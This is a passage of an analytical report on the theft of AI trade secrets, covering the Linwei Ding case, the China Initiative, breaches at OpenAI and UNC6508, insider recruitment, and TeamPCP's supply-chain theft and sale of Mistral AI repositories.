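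In June the judge upheld the ordinary theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage charges. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine this kind of charge.

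Chhabria found only that prosecutors had not proved what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files. He did not find that the files would have been useless to China, or that Ding would have refused to share them.

Other espionage convictions have survived. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiring to commit economic espionage. According to the Justice Department, Zheng's ventures in China had received financial and other support from the Chinese government, a link that the prosecutors in Ding's case lacked. But these cases can also fail late. In July 2026 the department dropped a 15-year-old prosecution of Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

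### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the probation office for no more than six, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. The defence wanted three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, that Ding was the main carer for his eight-year-old son and that no technology company would trust him again. The judge answered that a sentence without prison was "hard to swallow" after what he called a systematic and brazen effort to steal.

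He also ordered Ding to pay Google about $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, reports a fine of $2,500, but Mint reports $25,000. The restitution and the fine, at either figure, are tiny compared with the savings calculated in the previous section for a good algorithmic secret, although restitution is based on the victim's losses, not on the secrets' potential value to a rival.

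The Justice Department has appealed against the espionage acquittals, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding has appealed against the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If the department wins, the espionage verdicts could be reinstated and Ding could face a longer sentence.

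On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in a significant theft or benefiting from one, which does not require proof that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct.

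### What engineers carry in their heads

Ding could not have memorised 14,000 pages of chip and software designs, so he had to copy files, and investigators used the records of that copying against him. An engineer who remembers a short technique leaves no such record, even if using it at a new company would be illegal.

Employers can avoid this problem by stopping people from joining a rival at all. Google DeepMind has done this in Britain with non-compete clauses. Such clauses are void in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which dates from 1872, voids almost any contract that restrains a person from practising a lawful profession. Since 2024 it has also been unlawful for an employer to try to enforce a non-compete clause against someone working in California, even if the person signed it in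 another state.

Some other states let a judge stop an employee from taking a new job on the theory that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets there. California's courts reject that theory. Under federal trade-secret law, too, a judge can't restrict what a departing employee does merely because of what the person knows; there must be evidence of threatened misuse. A Californian employer can still forbid outside work while someone is on its staff, as Google did, demand its documents back when the person leaves, and sue over stolen secrets. California's rule helps companies learn from one another, and some economists credit it with part of Silicon Valley's success. It also means that companies rely heavily on former employees not to reveal secrets that were never written down.

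xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, shows where the line falls. In its complaint of August 2025, xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential material about the technology behind its Grok models to storage he controlled, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI and after he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock. It also alleged that he had admitted taking files and had tried to cover his tracks. The public complaint described the material only in broad terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was training code. In September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its information. She could do this because xAI had offered evidence of copying. Li's knowledge of how Grok worked would not have been enough.

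xAI then sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching staff in order to get at its secrets. That claim ran into the same distinction. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint, with permission to file a revised one, because xAI had described what its former employees did but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged them to steal or used what they took. Her ruling did not decide the separate claims against Li. Even with evidence that files have left the building, a company may struggle to show that a competitor gained from them.

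### The China Initiative

At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. After the verdict, Ding's lawyers claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge rejected that claim. In the preceding decade, the US government had accused a number of Chinese-born scientists of serving China and then failed to prove it.

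The best-known accusations came under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors charged many academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or university posts on grant applications and other forms, rather than with espionage or theft. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the initiative's cases in December 2021 and found that only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

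Several of the academic cases failed. The FBI investigated Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years without finding evidence of spying, and prosecutors then charged him with hiding his ties to a Chinese university. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted having wrongly told others that Hu had links to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest in January 2021, because they concluded that they could not prove he had been obliged to disclose the Chinese connections in question.

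The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then ran its National Security Division, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors had acted out of prejudice, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

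These fears matter for protecting AI secrets because American AI depends heavily on such people. The think tank MacroPolo found that among the top AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Researchers who return to China because they feel under suspicion can lawfully take their experience with them.

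## The 2023 breach at OpenAI and Chinese state hacking of AI research

Ding copied files that his job allowed him to read, but outsiders have also obtained AI secrets by breaking into researchers' messaging and email systems. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology. That September, hackers whom Google links to China broke into a North American medical research institution, stayed for more than two years, and collected emails on subjects including AI. Nobody has reported that the hackers obtained training code or model weights in either breach.

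### What the hacker took from OpenAI

OpenAI told its staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, in a story that The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker stole details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

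Reading a discussion of a method can be enough to reproduce it. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, can be summarized in one sentence: drop the second network, and score each answer against other answers to the same question. Before DeepSeek published the method, an engineer at a rival company that already had a reinforcement-learning system could have written the code in an afternoon after reading that summary and a colleague's remark that it worked on a large model.

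A forum may also contain knowledge that finished code lacks, because researchers use forums to report failed experiments, argue about settings and explain why they gave up on an idea. But the messages are scattered and sometimes wrong, and they seldom include every setting.

Nobody has said publicly which techniques the hacker read about, or whether anyone else received the details. There is no evidence that a competitor or a government gained from the breach.

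### Why OpenAI did not disclose it

According to the Times, OpenAI's executives kept the breach private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government. OpenAI did not report the break-in to the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency.

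The first reason fits American breach-notification laws, which mostly protect personal data and do not generally require a company to announce the theft of a research idea. The second is weaker, because a private hacker can sell or give away what they find, and a company that knows of no link to a government may not have looked hard enough. The FBI could have compared the break-in with others that OpenAI had never seen.

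Many people in the industry also thought at the time that little was at stake. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else had it, though it might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road".

Some OpenAI employees were more worried. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, sent the board a memo saying the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but he called the dismissal politically motivated. He later argued publicly that stolen secrets could cost the United States its lead in AI.

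On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said the company had formally warned him for sending the memo to board members, and a personnel officer had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. He also said managers had cited the memo as a major reason for firing him. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns about security "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

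OpenAI cannot legally refuse to hire people because of their nationality, which limits how it can respond to such worries. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and would have to work out how to handle the risks of hiring them.

### UNC6508 and its victims

UNC6508 is Google's name for the hackers who broke into the medical research institution. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) described the group in detail on 15 June in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*. Its known victims are in the United States and Canada and include hospitals and other clinical providers, academic medical centres, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators. Google has not named the victims.

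The earliest known break-in was in September 2023. The hackers entered through a server running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases, and spent more than a year recording the passwords of people who logged in. One of those passwords also opened an administrator's account on the institution's wider network. From there, the hackers set the email system to send them a hidden copy of any message that matched their search terms.

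There were nearly 150 of these terms, according to Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. They covered military strategy, foreign policy, advanced technology and medical research, and included specific people's phone numbers and email addresses. One was "Chikungunya", a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025, so somebody was probably still adding to the list that summer. Google discovered the group late that year. It disabled the email account receiving the messages and notified the victims.

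Google has reported that the group stole passwords and emails. It lists AI among the subjects the group was looking for, but does not say in its June report that the group took any AI code, training data or weights. A medical university is unlikely to hold the training code of a leading language model. Its researchers' emails are more likely to contain unpublished results, grant plans and correspondence with military partners, which a government might want for other reasons.

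Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, put more emphasis on AI than Google's previous account of UNC6508. It described a campaign aimed specifically at proprietary AI research in academic, medical and military institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. SiliconANGLE reported that Google also suspects UNC6508 of running freely available AI models inside its victims' cloud accounts. This would let the hackers steal computing power and avoid the monitoring that commercial AI services carry out.

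Google's next report, on 16 November, dealt largely with hackers' growing use of automation, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. The full size of the UNC6508 campaign is still unclear. In June, Patrick Whitsell of Google said in CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected* that the known victims were probably "only a fraction" of the total and that several other possible break-ins were under investigation.

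In September, Morris noted in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that China's embassy had rejected the hacking allegations. Embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu had responded to an earlier Google accusation about a different group by saying that China "consistently opposes and combats hacking activities in accordance with the law", according to *Google Disrupts Chinese Group That Hacked At Least 53 Entities*.

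### How analysts attribute a break-in

Analysts usually begin by asking whether one group carried out several break-ins. They compare the servers and software the intruders used, their working habits and their choice of victims. When the evidence links the break-ins but matches no known group, Google gives the activity a number and the label "UNC", short for "uncategorised". Bloomberg Law's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Diplomats in Asia, Google Says* describes the label as covering linked activity that analysts have not yet placed under another group.

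Whitsell and colleagues attribute the research campaign to UNC6508 with "high confidence". The break-ins shared some infrastructure, and the intruders used the same custom malware on REDCap servers and targeted the same medical and defence subjects. These overlaps are good evidence that the same people carried out all the break-ins.

There is less evidence about who employs the hackers in UNC6508. For this, Google relies on the group's interests, which match the Chinese government's, and on its methods. Luke McNamara, a senior Google analyst, told Reuters that these were broadly consistent with many years of Chinese-linked hacking. Google cautiously calls UNC6508 a "PRC-nexus" group, meaning one connected in some way with the People's Republic of China. Some news reports went further and called it state-sponsored.

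The choice of targets is a fairly strong clue in this case, because few ordinary criminals would want both American plans in the Pacific and research on chikungunya. But a freelance hacker who hoped to sell to the Chinese state would search for the same things. Network addresses are less helpful because UNC6508 sent its traffic through hacked routers and other devices in the United States, so its logins appeared to come from there. Malicious software can also mislead investigators, since groups buy it from one another and copy it.

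Governments can obtain evidence that a company can't, such as intercepted messages, informants' reports and records obtained by court order. They seldom publish it unless they bring charges. OpenAI did not ask for such help in 2023, so it based its belief that a private individual had broken in on what it could find out itself.

### State service, contractor or criminal

Even good evidence of who a hacker is may not show whom the hacker was working for. China gathers intelligence through its Ministry of State Security (MSS), its police ministry and its armed forces, but private contractors and hackers often work alongside them, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. Officials can also put pressure on ordinary citizens. Lawyers for Liren Lai, who pleaded guilty in a US case about recruiting Navy personnel for the MSS, wrote that a person in his position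 "is not free to tell the MSS no".

In February 2024, somebody leaked a large set of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors said that i-Soon carried out some break-ins at the request of the two ministries and others on its own initiative, then tried to sell the ministries what it stole. The state could therefore acquire stolen material even when no official had ordered the break-in. i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox.

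The broader term "state-linked actor" avoids some of this difficulty because it covers anyone who works for a government, takes directions from it or knowingly supplies it. Knowing that someone is state-linked may be enough for a company defending its network, but a prosecutor needs to know more, as the collapse of the espionage charges against Ding showed.

Criminals now steal AI material too. In the second quarter of 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported, extortion gangs took models, prompts, source code and research from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe, and threatened to publish the material unless the companies paid. If a gang does publish it, any government can read it. Governments can also buy stolen code. In 2026, after a supply-chain attack (a break-in through software that the victim trusted), hackers offered the French developer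 Mistral AI's source code for sale for only $25,000.

### Recruited insiders and false employees

A state can also steal a company's technology by persuading an employee to help. The best-documented Chinese attempt concerned jet engines. Yanjun Xu, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk in Nanjing in 2017. Xu then asked for technical information, including a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, but by then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. The evidence included his messages and his position in the ministry, so prosecutors did not have to infer a link to the state from a business plan, as they did with Ding.

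No such clear case has emerged at a leading AI company, but prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025, with illegally intercepting conversations. The Department of Justice announced the charge on 13 October 2026 in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's security team had found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say executives often discussed unpublished research in that room and met government officials there around the time the device was in place (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

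Prosecutors also say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Agents arrested him three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, and the charge does not accuse him of working for the Saudi government. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). But a recorder in such a room could capture people explaining their work to one another, which is much the same material the hacker found in OpenAI's forum in 2023.

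Some officials in the United States also suspect that Alice Huang, a business associate of Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, was working with Chinese intelligence. A former director of operations at Britain's foreign-intelligence service told Mint that nobody has offered solid evidence either way. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that national security had been compromised, and China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Nvidia's most valuable secrets concern chips rather than training code.

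Research funding can serve the same purpose as recruitment. In September 2026 Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, warned that a Chinese institute had been paying for British academic research on AI and passing the results to China's main spy agency. MI5 said more than 100 academics might have helped unknowingly.

North Korea has placed workers inside foreign companies. They apply for remote programming jobs under stolen or borrowed identities, and accomplices in the United States keep the laptops employers send so that the workers appear to be in the country. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a scheme that had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. One participant gained access to files, some of them export-controlled, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

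The North Korean workers mainly aim to earn wages for their government, but the jobs also give them access to code. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some of these workers had copied their employers' code repositories to personal accounts and held the material to ransom. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security company that trains other companies' staff to recognise scams, accidentally hired one as a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. The new employee's laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 noticed and said that it had lost no data.

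A group of suspected North Korean hackers also used false recruiter profiles to approach people at cryptocurrency companies, then tampered with the settings of an AI coding assistant inside the companies' private code repositories, according to Coin Insider's account of Google's November report. The same kind of access at an AI company could expose training code.

### What the public record lacks

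No foreign state is publicly confirmed to have obtained a frontier AI company's training code. In October 2024, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group, which it called SweetSpecter, had emailed malware to its employees. The company said the attempt had failed and that its filters had stopped the messages sent to work addresses.

In February 2026, Google (2026) said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are skilled, long-term intruders who usually work for governments. This evidence is useful but limited to models and products, so an attack on a researcher's messages might not count. It also covers only what Google could see, and a rival developer has little reason to give Google details of break-ins it has suffered.

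Several well-placed people suspect that states have had more success. Amodei thought that thieves might be getting companies' algorithmic secrets. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in March 2024 that he assumed China was downloading all the American laboratories' research and code every night. Mint reported that intelligence officials suspect China is hacking into large data sets around the world partly to train its AI models, although that would be theft of data rather than code. None of them has published evidence that outsiders could check.

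There is better support for the more modest claim that a capable state could break into an AI company's systems. In *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, Hayes quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as saying in November 2026 that "we are not able to adequately secure AI developments". Hayes also reports that friendly hackers found a way into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in 72 hours, and that a start-up got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12. If those accounts are right, a state's hackers could probably do the same, though they would still have to find the training code and get it out.

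The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The public learned of the OpenAI breach 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people spoke to a newspaper. UNC6508 went unnoticed for about two years. A company that discovers a theft may keep it secret to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency may do the same to protect its source. The theft of a short technique may leave no copied file to find. A strong Chinese model would not prove a theft either, as explained earlier.

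## Mistral AI's source code offered for sale at $25,000

In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories belonging to the French developer Mistral AI for $25,000. A repository is a project folder that also keeps a history of changes to its code. TeamPCP said the repositories for sale included programs for training and fine-tuning Mistral's models. Mistral confirmed that hackers had got into a system it uses to manage code, but said they had not reached its core repositories.

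### How the hackers reached Mistral

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code that other people maintain and publish on public registries. A hacker who alters a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. TeamPCP became known for such supply-chain attacks in late 2025, according to journalist Brian Krebs's site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The group's malware collected passwords and access keys from each developer it infected. Some of those developers also maintained packages, and the group used their keys to publish altered versions.

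*Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) traces the 2026 campaign to late February, when the group stole an access token from Aqua Security. Aqua makes Trivy, a program that checks other software for security flaws. The company replaced its credentials but missed some, and on 19 March the group released a malicious version of Trivy that entered thousands of automated build systems.

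The malware that hit Mistral in May was a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread from package to package by itself. Security researcher Charlie Eriksen said TeamPCP had cloned it from a worm that unknown hackers released in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). He did not think the group was especially sophisticated, but he thought it was good at quickly using techniques that others had published.

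The worm had got into packages from TanStack, a free collection of tools for building user interfaces, and then reached a Mistral developer's device. According to Mistral's security notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the worm published altered versions of the packages that customers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. One set of altered packages did not work because the malicious part depended on a missing file. The other stole credentials from Linux computers. Each set was online for about three hours on the night of 11 May.

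Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May after finding no effect on its "global infrastructure". Its notice does not mention stolen repositories. In an account to the site French Breaches, quoted by the French technology site Clubic, the hackers said they had obtained Mistral's access tokens through the worm and hurried to copy the repositories before the company noticed and cancelled the tokens. If so, they took what they could reach quickly and had little chance to look for the most valuable code.

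### What was in the archive

The archive held about 5 gigabytes, or an average of 11 megabytes per repository. According to the post, the code was for training, fine-tuning, benchmarking, delivering and running models in experiments and future projects. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP promised to sell to only one buyer and invited offers below $25,000. If nobody bought the files within a week, the group would publish them for free. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, says the group also offered to delete the files if Mistral paid.

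The post listed some of the repositories but contained no samples or technical proof. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reproduced 24 of the names. Two refer to fine-tuning and two to inference, which means running a finished model. None refers explicitly to pre-training, the most expensive stage, although names such as "typhoon" and "turbine" could refer to anything. Many of the others seem to be ordinary business projects: a dashboard, the third version of a website, a customer-care tool, assistants for finance and legal work, and a folder whose name suggests a bid for a contract with the drug company Pfizer.

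Even the items that sound valuable may contain little that is secret. Mistral publishes free tools called mistral-finetune, mistral-inference and mistral-common, and the list has the same three names with "internal" or "private" added. Another item, xformers, has the same name as a free library from Meta. The internal versions could include improvements that Mistral had decided not to release, or they could be much the same as the public ones, with some settings for the company's own machines.

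Mistral lets anyone download the weights of many of its models but keeps its training logic and datasets proprietary, according to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*. Its training code is therefore often a more useful target for a thief than its weights.

Mistral told the news site BleepingComputer that the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that the hackers had not compromised its research and testing environments, its hosted services or its users' data. A spokesperson told French newspapers that the attackers had sent the company an extract from one of the repositories. According to Clubic, it contained code for managing customers, subscriptions, billing and data exports.

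Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, because TeamPCP wanted a buyer and Mistral wanted to keep its customers' confidence. But the accounts conflict less than they first seem to. "Core" is Mistral's own word, and a company could easily keep an internal fine-tuning tool outside the repositories it considers core. The extract is the best evidence, and it supports Mistral, since billing code has nothing to do with training. It is not conclusive, because a seller with something better might not want to show it.

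### The arrests and a second listing

On 26 August police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with a combined 14 offences. They allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and took payment in cryptocurrency (Martin, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, 2026). Investigators estimate that the group's campaign affected more than 1,000 organisations, exposed more than 500,000 credentials and cost victims hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. The hackers took at least 300 gigabytes of data, of which the Mistral archive made up less than 2%. One of the men was denied bail, and the court set the next hearing for 18 September (Computer Crime Research Center, *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group*, 2026).

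It is unclear whether either man was involved in the Mistral sale. KrebsOnSecurity, which interviewed the group's spokesperson in July, identifies him as the younger man. The spokesperson said he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, two months before the theft from Mistral, and that somebody else had taken over. He also said he had earned only about $20,000 from the group's activities. That figure is hard to reconcile with the police charge against the 21-year-old, which alleges dealing in criminal proceeds worth at least 100,000 Australian dollars.

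Three weeks after the arrests, someone advertised Mistral's code again, in a criminal forum post titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) dates the post to 17 September and reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) dates it to 16 September and reports that four repository names had also appeared in the May list.

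The overlap suggests that someone was reselling the old files, but it does not prove this, because companies keep the same repository names for years and a new thief would have found the same names. The dates inside the files would be better evidence, because code that Mistral's engineers wrote after mid-May could not have come from the first theft.

If these were the May files, TeamPCP's promised exclusive sale had either not happened or not stayed exclusive. The group may have kept a copy, a buyer may have been reselling one, or nobody had bought the archive and another member was trying again. The FBI had already warned in a 2 July notice, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), that TeamPCP worked with other criminal groups and that they would probably use its stolen data long after the original break-ins.

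### OpenAI, GitHub and Mercor

The altered TanStack packages also infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. According to CNews, the hackers obtained some credentials from the limited set of internal source-code repositories these employees could access. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the credentials. It replaced the certificates that show its apps are genuine and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps. There is no public evidence that the hackers got any training code.

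At Mistral, one infected device may have given the hackers access to 450 repositories. The two infected devices at OpenAI seem to have exposed much less, although the only accounts come from the companies and the thieves. The damage from such an attack depends heavily on what a single developer's computer can access.

Hackers stole about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where many companies store their code, after an employee installed an altered extension for a code editor. TeamPCP offered them for $95,000, Hackread reported. That is $25 a repository, compared with $56 for Mistral's. GitHub said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached customer information outside its internal repositories, according to The Hacker News (2026). A theft of customers' private repositories would have been far more serious for AI companies, some of which keep their code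 on GitHub.

Mercor lost training data after it was hit by the March attack on LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to more than 100 language models. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade examples for AI developers. The security firm CloudSEK found that the LiteLLM attack had collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, according to KrebsOnSecurity. An extortion group using the name Lapsus$ then claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data, 800 times the size of the Mistral archive. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether its own training data had been exposed.

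A rival that obtains a developer's training tasks and the instructions for marking them can learn part of its training method, including which skills the developer is trying to teach and what it rewards in reinforcement learning. The rival could also use the same tasks on its own model without seeing any of the developer's code.

One defence against these attacks is to wait before installing updates. The FBI advises companies not to install a new version of a package until it is about seven days old, and in July GitHub added a three-day delay to its automatic update tool. Either delay would have kept Mistral's altered packages off a customer's machines, because they were online for only about three hours. Eriksen told Otto that he expects other groups to do what TeamPCP did.

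### Why the price was so low

TeamPCP asked for $25,000. Dario Amodei has said that some secrets a few lines long are worth $100 million, which is 4,000 times as much. The asking price was also within the range that the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged its government clients for the contents of a single email inbox.

The asking price on a criminal forum doesn't establish what the code was worth. The sellers were in a hurry and may not have known what they had. They were also used to small sums, having run a hacking contest in May with a first prize of $1,000. But they had invited offers from anyone, and even a well-informed seller would have struggled to get much more.

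In a 1962 essay on how markets reward invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the basic difficulty of selling information: "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". Once he has it, he no longer needs to pay. Companies that trade in ideas lawfully can get around this with patents and confidentiality agreements. When the code is stolen, neither side can sue if the buyer looks at it and leaves without paying, or if the thief delivers something worthless.

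A seller with a large archive can show a buyer one file and hold back the rest. That file proves the theft was real, but the buyer learns little from it about the others, and can't judge the quality of a training recipe from billing code. If a technique is only a few lines long, the seller can't show a useful sample without revealing all of it.

A seller cannot prove that no other copy of the code exists, and how much this matters depends on the buyer. A developer that uses a technique from the code to cut its computing costs saves the same amount whether or not others have it, although it gains less of an advantage over them if they do. A dealer who hopes to resell the code could find many copies already on the market. If Mistral had paid to have the files deleted, it could not have verified that every copy was gone.

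TeamPCP weakened its position by threatening to publish everything within a week. The threat pressured Mistral, but it also gave everyone else a reason to wait and get the files for free.

Then there is the question of what a buyer could expect to find. Most of any company's code is routine, and only some of Mistral's had to do with models at all. Suppose that a buyer would otherwise spend C on compute, and believes there is a probability p that the archive contains a technique it lacks, with a compute multiplier of m. Using the formula for savings given earlier, the most it should pay is

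p × C(1 − 1/m) − s

where s is the cost of searching the files and testing whatever looks useful. If C is $100 million, m is 1.1 and p is one in a hundred, the first part comes to about $91,000. A few months' work by one or two engineers could use up most of that. A developer with a tenth of the compute would expect to save $9,000, which is less than the asking price even if the search cost nothing. The probability here is invented, but it shows how a technique worth $9 million to a company that knew about it could fetch very little as one unidentified item among 450 repositories.

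The few companies with billions of dollars to spend on compute could afford to gamble on the files, but most of them have a lot to lose. A company that bought the files could face the same kind of charge as Ding, and would have to trust every engineer who handled the code to keep the purchase secret. A developer whose government would protect it has less to fear. But the strongest Chinese developers already have good training systems and publish many of their methods, so they probably would not have learned much from Mistral's fine-tuning tools.

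None of this tells us what a leading American company's best technique would fetch from a buyer who knew exactly what it was.

### A market where states do buy secret code

Governments regularly buy exploits, which are short, secret programs that use an unknown flaw in a phone or computer to break into it. Their intelligence agencies get them from specialist companies and brokers. Peter Williams, an Australian, stole some from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. Lyngaas reports in *Former US defense contractor employee pleads guilty to selling hacking tools* that British business records list Williams as a former general manager of Trenchant, which belongs to the American defence contractor L3Harris. The tools were meant only for the US government and selected allies.

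Williams pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, he had taken at least eight components over three years and sold them under written contracts for an initial payment and further payments for support. The department put his employer's loss at $35 million. Williams received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

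That month, the Treasury sanctioned the broker, a St Petersburg company that trades as Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The sanctions froze any assets they had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. The State Department also sanctioned them under the law on stolen trade secrets that it used against Linwei Ding's company eight months later. The Treasury said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, but did not name the user. The broker advertises the Russian government as a customer, but American officials have not publicly said that Russia obtained these tools.

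Williams earned about $160,000 for each component, more than six times what TeamPCP wanted for all 450 of Mistral's repositories. Exploits are much easier to sell than training code because a buyer can test them. The seller can break into a phone while the buyer watches, which shows that the tool works without revealing how. Payment in instalments gives the seller a reason to keep the tool working and not sell it to others. Brokers also publish what they will pay, and Operation Zero has advertised up to $20 million for a set of tools that can take over a modern phone. An agency that buys an exploit can use it without owning a data centre.

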